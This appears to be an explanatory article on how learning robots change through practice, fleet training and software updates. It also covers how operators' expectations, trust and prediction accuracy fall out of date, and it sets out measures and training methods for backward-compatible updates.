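# Explaining how learning robots change over time, so that operators' expectations stay accurate

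## Learning robots and the expectations their operators form

A learning robot keeps changing its behaviour after deployment, because it learns from its own experience, people teach it, or its developer retrains its software. Its operators are the people who rely on it, supervise it or work beside it. They learn through use what it does well and where it fails, and any later change can make part of that knowledge false. Research on how to explain these changes draws on robotics, human-robot interaction, and work on software that advises human decision-makers. Much of the evidence comes from such software and from simulated agents, so it is often unclear how far it applies to physical robots.

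Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, describe a simple case in which a battery-powered rover takes pictures and collects rock samples. The mission planner knows that the rover will collect a sample whenever its battery is at least half full. Then an update makes the rover require a full battery, but nobody tells the planner. The next plan sends the rover to a rock at half charge, and it collects nothing. Each sample also drains a full battery to half. That used to leave enough charge for another sample, but now the rover must recharge first. Nayyar and colleagues warn that such a change could jeopardise several missions if nobody caught it in time.

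The rover is imaginary, a variant of a standard test problem for planning software, and the paper goes on to present an algorithm that recovers the new rule by querying the agent. The planner's position is realistic enough, though. Their belief was correct and became false without any mistake on their part. Watching the rover might not have revealed the change, since a rover that happens to start every job fully charged behaves the same way under both rules.

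### How a policy changes after deployment

The rover's rule can be stated in a sentence because its designers wrote it in symbols. Most current learning robots have no rule that can be stated this way, because a robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, is now usually a large neural network. Many of these networks are vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes how they turn camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's state into motor commands.

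*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a paper on training up to 96 robots together, writes such a policy as $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, g)$. Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$, $g$ is the instruction, and $A_t$ is the short run of movements the policy outputs. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. After an update changes $\theta$, the robot looks the same and takes the same instructions, but it can move differently in the same scene. No single number in $\theta$ corresponds to "needs a full battery", so an operator learns nothing useful by comparing the old parameters with the new ones.

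One source of new parameters is the robot's own practice. Su (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects*, gives the example of a robot that at first finds a washing machine's quick-wash mode by repeatedly looking and pressing buttons, and later discovers a short fixed sequence that does the same job. In Su's experiments on shortening routines, the average length fell from 13.0 actions to 4.0. An operator used to the robot checking the display between presses would see those checks disappear, and might reasonably wonder whether something had broken. Practice can also change success rates quickly. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports four real manipulation tasks on which success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores each attempt and training makes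 the better-scoring actions more likely.

Human correction is another source. The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines it with practice in a method called Recap: people first demonstrate a task, then coach the robot by correcting its mistakes, and then leave it to practise alone. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*, tested Recap on a stationary two-armed robot that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. Compared with a version that lacked the on-the-job experience, the robot completed more than twice as many espresso drinks and mixed laundry items per hour, and it failed about half as often. (The first version of *π*0.6* appeared in November 2025.)

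Two results in that paper matter more to an operator than the headline figures. Box-assembly throughput fell after the first round of retraining and doubled in the second, so anyone who judged the method after one round would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where it was heading. In a separate test, the developers set out to remove one specific mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar in the wrong place. The earlier version often failed, but two rounds of 600 attempts each brought success to 97%, so operators who had learned to watch for the collar could stop doing so.

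Change is even harder to see in a fleet, because a robot can improve through experience that its own operator never saw. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared policy on 16 two-armed AgiBot robots. It reached an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks, with the largest gains on long ones such as brewing tea. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used a larger fleet of 96 AgiBot robots. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure. The training software took the last few seconds before a failure, searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and gave those moments more weight in the next round of training. Success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% on packing a phone and its accessories into a box, and from 81.0% to 97.3% on average over five tasks.

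The tests there used two robots that had contributed nothing to the training data, so an operator beside one of them would have seen it get better at packing phones without having packed any. More training can also make a policy worse. When only eight robots supplied the experience, the policy performed worse after training than before, both at packing phones and at assembling a stool. All these figures are averages from developers testing their own methods on tasks they chose, so an operator who reads "98.3%" still doesn't know which phones the robot will fail to pack.

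The last and most familiar route is a new version of the software. A customer quoted on Physical Intelligence's website says its robots' reliability and throughput clearly improved with each model generation they received.

### When updates arrive, and on which robots

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes three schedules for updating: conventional, dynamic and continuous. The paper covers decision aids, mostly medical ones, but the scheme describes how a developer organises its work, so it applies fairly easily to robots. Under conventional updating, the developer changes the system infrequently, when users report a problem or an occasional audit finds one, and gathers new training data as needed. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring of performance, but each update is still a separate event. Under continuous updating, monitoring, data collection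 and retraining run in a constant loop, which the developer uses to improve the system as well as maintain it.

With Recap, the developer collects experience, retrains the robot and repeats, so an operator can at least ask on which day the robot changed. *SOP* (2026), another AgiBot system, comes close to the continuous schedule. Robots upload each finished attempt, a central computer keeps retraining the shared policy, and the new parameters typically reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot switches to them at a safe point, for instance between two attempts. The designers chose that point to keep the training records clean, but it does little to help a person watching, who may see the robot put down one shirt and pick up the next with no sign that the policy has changed.

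The update frequency that works best for training may not suit operators. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 16 robots packing phones had a success rate of 86.7% when they received a new policy every 500 training steps, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500.

Hatherley also distinguishes two ways a system can give inconsistent diagnoses. Suppose a doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets different diagnoses. The system has changed over time, which Hatherley calls diachronic evolution. The doctor could also get different diagnoses by entering the same findings at two hospitals, each of which has updated its own copy of the system on its own patients. Hatherley calls this synchronic variation. Copies come to differ like this only if they train separately, on different data or on the same data in a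 different order. In both cases the doctor may be unable to find out why the diagnoses differ, which Hatherley calls update opacity.

A fleet with one shared policy mostly avoids lasting differences between its robots, although they can run different versions for a while as learning proceeds. Robots that adapt on their own do develop lasting differences. For example, two of Su's washing-machine robots in homes with different machines will probably settle on different routines, so a technician who knows one well will know less about the other than their shared model name might lead them to expect. *Learning from Fleet Experience* notes that robots of the same model also vary in hardware and calibration, so identical software can behave slightly differently on each.

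### What operators come to expect

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works. Ramaraj (2021), in *Robots that Help Humans Build Better Mental Models of Robots*, describes a mental model of a robot as including its knowledge, capabilities, shortcomings, goals and intentions. In practice, the model consists of expectations such as "it can handle stiff cardboard, but it will drop that wet towel".

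People start forming expectations of a learning robot before they have any evidence. In *What you need to know about a learning robot*, Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023) review earlier studies in which a robot's social cues and humanlike movement shaped what people thought it could do. They add that years of misleading portrayals of robots in the media encourage false assumptions. A robot's human appearance may lead people to guess that it also learns like a human. Operators then adjust their expectations throughout the interaction as they see what the robot does. But they adjust only for what they happen to see, so a belief about a rare situation can last for months after an update has made it false if the situation doesn't come up.

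Operators need a mental model of the robot because they have to act before they know how things will turn out. Hatherley writes that people learn through repeated use when to accept a decision aid's output. A robot's operator has more options, and must decide while the arm is still moving whether to leave the robot alone, correct it or take over completely. One common training method, HG-DAgger, depends on this judgement. As *SOP* describes it, a human supervisor takes control when the robot is about to fail. The supervisor has to predict that failure from their mental model of the robot.

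An update to a robot can change whether its supervisor should take over. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one task was to plug in a charger, unplug the cable from a phone and set the phone down in its place. Before fleet training, the robots succeeded in 60.0% of attempts, while people driving the same kind of robot by remote control succeeded in about 72%, so taking over looked reasonable. After fleet training, the robots succeeded in 97.5%, and a supervisor with the same skill as before who kept taking over out of habit would probably have made things worse. The gap is large, even though the comparison is rough because those people did the whole task by remote control, whereas a real takeover starts partway through, when something is already going wrong.

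### Teachers, supervisors and co-workers

Different operators need different information. A teacher, meaning an operator who also trains the robot, needs to know what the robot has learned so far and in what terms. Ramaraj divides this into what the robot perceives, what it knows from earlier lessons, and whether it can apply that knowledge to the current task. In one of Ramaraj's examples, a teacher correctly tells a robot that a blue block is on a green block, and the robot replies that it doesn't see this. The robot has learned only the terms "small block" and "medium block". The teacher can't tell that from the reply, and could easily assume the camera is at fault and try adjusting it.

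Supervisors more often have trouble because there are too many robots to follow closely. During the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators labelled outcomes, reset the scenes and watched for safety problems while about 65 robots worked at any one time and the fleet finished 24 attempts a minute. A supervisor in that position needs to know at which step failures now tend to happen and whether that step has changed with the latest version. The customer that Physical Intelligence quotes says that its remote intervention team gets less tired with the newer model, but a team that steps in less often probably also sees fewer of the failures that would keep its understanding of the robot up to date.

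Co-workers share a space or a job with the robot and may never give it an instruction. They mostly need to know what it will do next and what they can leave to it. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, an early statement of the problem, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) imagine two human-robot pairs searching a damaged building. A third area needs searching, and each person assumes the other will search it. One of the robots takes on the area and tells its human partner, who passes the news along. The paper is mainly about what the robot should know about the person, but the plan works only if the person also has an accurate idea of what the robot can search. If an update had changed that without the person knowing, the third area might go unsearched while everyone believed it was covered.

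When one person holds more than one of these roles, their wrong expectations can affect what the robot learns. A supervisor who takes over in *SOP* is also teaching, because the correction becomes training data. Beierling and colleagues note that people who demonstrate a movement to a robot with eyes tend to add extra gestures to help it follow, and the robot may learn the gestures as part of the task. They also note that people who train by giving rewards sometimes give them as encouragement, which reinforces whatever the robot was doing at the time.

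## What makes an operator's expectations accurate, and how to measure it

An operator's expectation is accurate if the robot, running its current policy, does what the operator expects in the situations they will meet at work. As the rover example showed, specifying the current policy matters a lot for a learning robot, because its policy changes over time.

People also expect several different things of a robot, and they can be right about one and wrong about the others. Imagine a robot that moves parcels from a belt into crates. It moves every cardboard box correctly but drops every shiny plastic bag, because its camera misjudges distances to reflective surfaces. Ninety percent of the parcels are boxes. The shift manager knows from the logs that the robot succeeds 90% of the time, but she thinks the failures are random. A co-worker at the belt can predict the arm's next movement, since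 it always swings over, comes straight down and closes its gripper, but he doesn't realise that it will drop the bags. The packer who picks up dropped parcels knows that they are always bags, but she thinks the robot fails half the time because she mostly sees failures. The technician knows about the camera, but has never worked a shift and couldn't say how glossy a box has to be before the robot drops it.

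An operator can know four separate things about the robot: how often it succeeds, what it will do next, where it fails and why it acts as it does.

### Knowing where the robot fails

For someone deciding whether to step in, the packer's knowledge is worth the most. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They define it, for decision aids, as a function

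$$f : (x, h(x)) \to \{T, F\}$$

where $x$ is the case, $h(x)$ is the system's recommendation, and the value is $T$ if the recommendation is correct. A person's mental model of the boundary is another function, $m : x' \to \{T, F\}$, which marks the cases in which they trust the system. The prime is there because the person and the system may have different information. A doctor may know that a patient skips their medication, for instance, when the records don't show it. For a robot, $h(x)$ becomes the movement it makes, and $T$ means that the movement succeeds.

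Accuracy is better measured by counting separately how often operators rely on the robot when it fails and how often they override it when it would have succeeded. The share of cases in which the two functions agree can mislead. If the manager trusts the robot with every parcel, her expectations match the outcome 90 times in 100, even though she foresaw none of the failures.

Those errors usually differ in severity. Bansal and colleagues built this difference into an online game in which players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a simulated system called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and refusing the advice and having the game compute the answer earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability $p$, accepting its advice makes money on average only if $0.04p - 0.16(1-p) > 0$, or $p > 0.8$. At those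 rates, the manager would earn \$2.00 on 100 parcels by accepting everything, and the packer would earn \$3.60 by refusing the bags. If a quarter of the parcels were bags, a manager who knew only the overall rate would do best to refuse everything and earn nothing, while the packer would still earn \$3.00.

Players had to learn Marvin's error boundary by trial and error. For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player first learned to override it on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour made no difference. Players earned less when the boundary took more conditions to describe. Physical robots are probably harder to learn, because the same policy may drop a bag on one attempt and hold it on the next. At best, the operator can know how likely the robot is to fail in each kind of situation.

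People who know when a system fails can also prevent failures. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research programme on explainable AI, describes a simulated battle in which researchers had planted failures in the computer-controlled agent. In one version, the agent stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this could use their own units to draw the enemies out of that quarter.

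### What operators know and what they think they know

Researchers can measure objective understanding by comparing an operator's mental model with the robot's actual behaviour, and subjective understanding by asking how well the operator thinks they understand the robot. Ratings are easier to collect than test results, and some studies use them instead. In *CoRI* (2025), a study of robots that announce their movements before touching a person, participants rated statements such as "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action". *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (2025) had people teach a robot to sand boxes and then rate how clear it was to them what the robot had learned. Someone with a clear but mistaken idea would score highly on either item.

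*Evaluating the Impact of Explainability on the Users' Mental Models of Robots* (Gebellí, Ros and colleagues, 2024) proposes tracking both kinds of understanding over time. It divides a mental model into completeness (how many aspects of the robot a person knows about) and correctness (how accurate that knowledge is). To measure what people believe they know, researchers ask about many aspects of the robot and allow "not known" as an answer. Perceived completeness is the share of aspects a person claims to know, and perceived correctness is their average self-rating on those aspects.

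How complete a mental model should be depends on the person. With a security robot, visitors need only a rough idea that it moves by itself and protects their privacy. Guards have to command it and help it recover from failures, and maintenance staff need to know nearly everything. Whatever a person needs to know should be correct. An update to a learning robot can make the operator's model less complete by adding a skill that nobody mentions, or less correct by changing a rule, as with the rover.

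Some of the same researchers then measured both kinds of understanding in a rehabilitation unit for elderly patients. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks while a robot patrolled the patients' rooms. The robot sent an alert to the staff's phones if it detected a person on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open.

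Staff could fill in the same questionnaire up to seven times: before a tutorial, straight after it, and once in each of the five weeks. Because of shifts and holidays, about 15 people took part in each round, and they completed 105 questionnaires in total. Six multiple-choice questions tested objective understanding, for example by asking what the robot does after a closed-door alarm or how it detects a standing person. After each answer, people rated how sure they were from 1 to 7. The researchers converted the test scores and the confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They also separated the features each person had received no information about from those the person could have learned about through the tutorial, by watching the robot or by requesting an explanation.

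Nineteen people answered both before and after the tutorial. On the topics it covered, their objective score rose from 0.13 to 0.42 and their confidence from 0.14 to 0.53. On the topics it left out, their objective score rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, which could easily be chance, but the tutorial still raised their confidence from 0.16 to 0.41.

Using the robot had a similar effect. The more hours people had spent logged in to its app, the more confident they were, even about features they'd had no way to learn about (a correlation of 0.30). Their answers about those features got worse with use (a correlation of −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot's behaviour differed from what people intuitively expected and that nothing corrected those expectations. Random guessing among the five answers would score 0.20. People who had worked near the robot for at least a month averaged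 0.17 on features they couldn't learn about and only 0.37 on those they could. Neither average differed significantly from that of people in their first week.

The study was small, and the correlations with use were calculated as if 67 questionnaires from at most 31 people were independent, which probably overstates their certainty. Confidence and test scores use different scales, so comparing their trends is safer than comparing their levels. None of the six questions asked when the robot's alerts were likely to be wrong, and the paper doesn't describe the robot as learning, so it bears only indirectly on error boundaries and updates. Still, the nursing staff used the robot in their own jobs for weeks, which is rare in this research, and it's hard to see why a robot that also kept changing would have left them better informed. They began unsure and became more confident, whereas the 2024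 framework had predicted that people would begin overconfident and gradually become realistic.

### Tests, probes and observed choices

Prediction tests measure accuracy most directly. The researcher presents a situation, asks what the robot will do or whether it will succeed, and checks the answer. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), for example, participants guess whether objects are inside a robot's field of view, and the researchers record the participants' confidence separately.

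Such tests cover only the situations that the researcher chose, and their scores mean little without a baseline. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, gave 101 people real evaluation data about robots doing kitchen tasks, then showed them videos of the robots succeeding or failing. Only one of the four kinds of information, an estimated success rate for the requested task, improved people's predictions. With that estimate, they were right 61.9% of the time, but the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so predicting success every time would have done slightly better. The scoring may partly explain the low accuracy, because the researchers didn't ask for yes-or-no predictions and counted a neutral answer about the robot's chances as a prediction of failure.

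Most participants also found it useful to have descriptions of likely failures, such as a robot grasping a can and then halting. These descriptions did not improve their predictions, but the test only scored predictions of whether the robot would fail. Someone standing ready to catch a vase also needs to know how the robot is likely to fail.

Situation-awareness probes test whether a person knows what is happening now and what will happen next. In the best-known version, the Situational Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the researcher freezes a simulated task and asks about its state. In other versions, the researcher asks without pausing the task, or people rate their own awareness. Probes can show that a supervisor has lost track of the task at that moment, but they don't test what the supervisor expects in situations that haven't come up. A planner watching a fully charged rover could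 answer every probe correctly without knowing that the rover's rule for low charge had changed.

Observed reliance is what the operator actually does. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people busy with another task chose whether to send a delivery robot out alone or control it manually. Accurate expectations are supposed to improve this kind of choice, but it also depends on how busy people are and how well they can do the job themselves, so a person may send out a robot they expect to fail.

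Totals can also hide mistakes. Some of the studies reviewed in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) treat trust as appropriate when people follow a robot's recommendations about as often as the robot is right. Suppose a robot is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a person follows it in 80. The rates match, but the person may have rejected 20 correct recommendations and followed all 20 wrong ones. Calibrated reliance means relying on the robot where it succeeds and not where it fails, so researchers have to compare choices with outcomes case by case.

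### Why more trust is not better understanding

Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires after the event, and *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) notes that they very rarely assess it from behaviour in real time. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Khavas, 2020) argues that trust needs calibrating rather than maximising. However, studies often report an increase in trust as a benefit, including several studies of robots that communicate what they have learned. An increase could mean that operators have noticed a real improvement in the robot, or that they have stopped noticing its failures.

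Even calibrated trust can be a weak standard. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) says that a person over-trusts a robot if they overestimate its chance of success, and under-trusts it if they underestimate that chance. If researchers apply this test to the overall success rate, the parcel manager's trust is perfectly calibrated.

In the delivery experiment, Mangalindan and colleagues compared several ways for the robot to protect or repair trust, including explanations, an apology with a promise, and denial. Long explanations repaired trust best after a failure, but denial prevented trust loss best. A denial contains no information about which deliveries the robot can manage. People were also more likely to send the robot out alone when their trust was high, so they could keep relying on it without having learned anything about its limits.

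The clearest evidence that trust and understanding can diverge comes from a study of a text classifier, not a robot. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed 200 people 20 short restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled positive or negative, then asked them to predict how it would label new sentences. People's ratings of the program's predictability were almost unrelated to how well they predicted its labels (a correlation of 0.05). After adjusting for their other ratings, people who felt the program was more predictable did predict its labels somewhat better, but those who trusted it more predicted them worse.

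Two variations in that experiment give reason to doubt ratings as a measure of how well people can predict a program. When the researchers added randomness to the program's scoring, people's predictions got worse, but they rated the program about as predictable as before. Showing the program's reasons as a heatmap instead of a bar chart made people rate it as more predictable but trust it less, with no detectable effect on their predictions. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people fell back on their own reading of each sentence. Operators may similarly assume that tasks that are easy for a person will be easy for a robot.

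### Measuring again after the robot changes

A test result describes one operator and one version of the robot. Suppose the packer takes a prediction test on Monday and gets every parcel right. After an update on Tuesday, the robot can handle bags but drops boxes with dark tape, which also make up 10 parcels in every 100. Nobody tells the packer, so she expects 10 failures that won't happen and misses 10 that will. Her score falls to 80%, although her expectations haven't changed. The manager, who trusts the robot with everything, still scores 90%. The packer's estimate of the success rate is still right, so a researcher who asked only about that would conclude that the update had done no harm.

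A second test is therefore necessary, but its score alone won't show whether the robot changed, the operator learned something, or both. Researchers can find out by comparing the new answers with how each version of the robot behaves. If the packer's answers still fit Monday's robot better than Tuesday's, her mental model is out of date. To make this comparison possible, the developer would have to record how the old version behaves in the same situations before installing the update.

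Gebellí and colleagues recommend measuring as often as possible, and at least before and after deployment and around any long break in use. With a learning robot, each noticeable update is another reason to measure. Few studies measure nearly this often. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers usually assess people's understanding of a learning robot with surveys after the experiment, and it lists real-time measurement as an open problem. Repeated ratings alone don't solve this problem. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) tracked people's trust in an AI system over 15 examples and found in its simplest analysis that trust declined, but the researchers could not obtain a reliable model of whether trust was also becoming better calibrated.

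Frequent testing can influence the operator, because a question about dark tape may prompt them to start watching for it. Some robots also change too fast for any such schedule. In a fleet like SOP's, the robot may have changed again before the operator finishes the questionnaire.

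## How an improved system can make the team perform worse

Tuesday's update did not change the parcel robot's success rate, but the packer's predictions still got worse. An update that raises the success rate can cause the same problem if the new version fails at jobs the old one could do, because operators will keep leaving those jobs to it.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in software that advises people (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019). In their example, a doctor uses a program that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, so that she can offer them extra support. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust it with elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Suppose she used to catch four of the old program's five mistakes in every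 hundred patients, so that one got through. The new program makes only two mistakes, but if she catches neither, the doctor and program together do worse than before.

### Compatible updates

In a companion workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), they borrow a term from software engineering. Engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs that rely on the software still work with it. Here the user's mental model takes the place of the older programs. Let $h_1$ be the old version and $h_2$ the new one. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sets of cases that the old and new versions get right, and let $M$ be the set of cases in which the user trusts the system. An update is locally compatible with the user's mental model if

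$$M \cap R_1 \subseteq R_2$$

In words, the new version must be right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. The update that made the parcel robot drop boxes with dark tape fails this test for the packer, who trusted the robot with every box, but passes for a colleague who has always moved dark-taped boxes by hand.

A developer with thousands of users can't check each person's mental model. The stricter definition therefore leaves the user out, and an update is globally compatible if

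$$R_1 \subseteq R_2$$

The new version must then be right everywhere the old one was, which makes the update locally compatible with any mental model at all. Few real updates are likely to manage this, so Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps:

$$C(h_1,h_2) = \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1|}$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of cases in a set. A score of 1 means the update broke nothing.

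### An update in the middle of the game

Bansal and colleagues used the assembly-line game with the simulated adviser Marvin again to test how an incompatible update affects people. Players still earned \$0.04 for accepting correct advice and lost \$0.16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the game compute the answer, which paid nothing and represented doing the job themselves. The game now lasted 150 rounds, and an update at round 75 raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

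Before the update, two features marked the objects that Marvin got wrong. It might fail on blue squares, for example. What happened next depended on the player's group:

- **Same error boundary:** Marvin became more accurate, but the features that marked its errors stayed the same.
- **Compatible error boundary:** Marvin now failed only on, say, small blue squares, so everything the player had learned to trust was still safe.
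- **Incompatible error boundary:** three features marked the errors here too, but they took in objects that Marvin used to get right.

Compared with players whose Marvin never changed, those with the compatible update earned more and those with the incompatible update earned less, even though their Marvin was now more accurate. Earnings in the incompatible group dropped after the update, then levelled off again as players learned the new boundary.

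### What an outdated habit costs

The loss is easiest to calculate for an operator who doesn't relearn at all. Suppose the old version of a system is right on 160 of 200 jobs and the new one on 170, and they have 144 of those successes in common. Compatibility is 144/160, or 0.90. The operator knows the old version perfectly. She accepts exactly the 160 jobs it got right and does the other 40 herself. At the game's rates she earns

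$$160 \times \$0.04 = \$6.40$$

before the update. Afterwards she accepts the same 160 jobs, but 16 of them now go wrong:

$$144 \times \$0.04 - 16 \times \$0.16 = \$5.76 - \$2.56 = \$3.20$$

So a system that has become more accurate halves her earnings. The new version also succeeds on 26 jobs that the old one got wrong, but she still does those herself and gains nothing from them. While her habits stay fixed, her earnings depend only on compatibility:

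$$160 \times [0.04C - 0.16(1-C)] = 32C - 25.60$$

Each percentage point of lost compatibility costs her 32 cents, and at a compatibility of 0.80 she earns nothing. The formula doesn't include the new version's accuracy.

Once she has spotted the 16 new failures and does those jobs herself, her earnings recover to \$5.76, still less than before the update. To earn more than she did then, she also has to find the 26 new successes, which would bring her to \$6.80. That step is probably harder with a physical robot. An operator sees the robot fail when she wrongly relies on it, but if she always does a certain job herself, she never sees that the robot could now do it.

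### What ordinary retraining does

Bansal and colleagues chose how Marvin's errors would change. To see how errors change in ordinary retraining, they trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, then compared the two. They did this for three separate tasks, predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in hospital. They used logistic regression and a multi-layer perceptron, which is a type of neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

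| Method | Prediction | Old model's score | New model's score | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Hospital mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

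The new model scored higher than the old one every time, but in the worst case, mortality prediction with logistic regression, it kept only 40% of the old model's correct recommendations. The neural network kept 76% on the same task, so compatibility depends a good deal on the training method.

The performance scores are areas under the ROC curve, not the share of recommendations that were right. For mortality, this area is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who dies than to one who survives, and guessing would get 0.5. A model can get better at ranking patients while its yes-or-no recommendations get worse. A compatibility of 0.40 more or less guarantees that the recommendations got worse if the old model was reasonably accurate. If the old recommendations were right for 70% of patients, the new ones could be right for at most 40% of that group, which is 28%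 of all patients, plus the remaining 30%, or 58% in total. This result is therefore a weaker example of "more accurate but incompatible" than it looks. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a bigger jump than most updates to a product already in use.

Standard training takes no account of which cases the old version got right. It minimises a loss $L$, a number that is small when the model gives a high probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

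$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D, \qquad D = \mathbb{1}(h_1(x)=y) \cdot L(x,y,h_2)$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, and $\mathbb{1}(h_1(x)=y)$ is 1 if the old model got the case right and 0 if it didn't. Dissonance therefore adds a second penalty for the new model's errors on cases the old model got right. The developer sets the weight of this penalty, $\lambda_c$. With $\lambda_c = 1$, such an error counts twice, and with $\lambda_c = 0$, training is ordinary.

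They also tried training the new model to imitate the old model's probabilities, either everywhere or only where the old model was right. Imitating them everywhere also copies the old model's mistakes. The selective version still did worse than dissonance on all three predictions, because it trains the new model to match the confidence of a less accurate one.

Raising $\lambda_c$ at first improved compatibility with little loss in performance. After roughly the halfway point, further gains in compatibility reduced performance noticeably more. A developer who has never considered compatibility can therefore probably gain some with almost no loss in performance, at least for classifiers like these.

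### How strong the evidence is

The game's payments made it easy for an update to reduce players' earnings. In the 75 rounds after the update, a player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin could expect to earn about \$2.40 if it had stayed at 80% accuracy and about \$2.55 at 85%. That 15-cent gain is smaller than the cost of one wrong acceptance. If the improvement had been larger or mistakes had cost less, the incompatible update might have left players better off.

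The groups were probably small as well. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), Bansal's dissertation, which includes this work, describes related experiments with the game that hired 25 online workers for each condition and excluded the bottom quarter as spammers. If the update experiment did the same, each result comes from about 19 people, and some of those excluded may have been honest players who found Marvin confusing.

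Players also recovered with practice, which suggests that much of the harm is temporary. Bansal found that most people playing with an unchanging Marvin ended up playing almost perfectly. But this depended on Marvin always erring inside its error boundary and never outside it. When it was sometimes right inside the boundary and sometimes wrong outside it, the share of players choosing the best action stayed near 50% throughout. Robots tend to fail in this less predictable way, so their operators may recover more slowly than the players did, or only partly. An operator whose robot changes every week may not recover at all before the next update.

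The game differs from work with a robot in other ways, which don't all affect the results in the same direction. Refusing Marvin's advice always produced the right answer, whereas an operator who takes over from a robot has to do the job and may do it badly. On the other hand, players couldn't check Marvin's advice, because the game set the right answers at random. A person watching a robot arm reach for the wrong side of a box can often see that something is wrong and stop it.

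A later experiment with a face-recognition tool suggests that being able to check may matter a lot. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. For each photograph, a model listed similar faces and the participant decided which, if any, showed the same man. Each person did eight searches. Each search randomly used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or its much better successor from 2021, and the participants didn't know which.

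They couldn't tell when the model had changed, and judged this correctly 48.87% of the time, about the same as chance. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it hadn't. Each search normally involved a new photograph, and differences between photographs may have hidden differences between models. An operator whose robot gets a different parcel every time has a similar problem.

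People identified slightly more of the true matches on their screens with the new model (63%) than with the old one (56%), and wrong identifications were about equally common with both. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement, but their measure covers only matches that the model displayed. The new model displayed 76% of the true matches in their benchmark, compared with 54% for the old one. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that people found 48% of all true matches with the new model and 30% with the old one, which is a substantial gain.

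So here an update that nobody noticed probably made the team better. That doesn't contradict the Marvin result, because these participants could compare the faces themselves, and the model switched at random, so they had little chance to form habits that an update could upset. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a Civil War photo website who knew they were switching between the two models. Those users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. One user reported that a face the old model had ranked second didn't appear in the new model's results at all. Regular users can evidently find that an update has lost some capabilities even when it is a clear improvement overall.

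Operators who notice a change may still carry on as before. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had people judge whether mushrooms were poisonous and whether borrowers would default, with advice from a model that changed halfway through. The update changed the model's stated reasons but not its advice. People noticed the new reasons, but there was no reliable sign that they followed the advice more or less often. That was sensible here, since the advice was just as good, but it means that a change in the stated reasons won't necessarily make operators more careful.

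### Robots that lose skills as they improve

The experiments with people all used advice on a screen. In robots, updates that improve a policy often break things it could do before. The available evidence on robots mostly concerns this first half of the problem.

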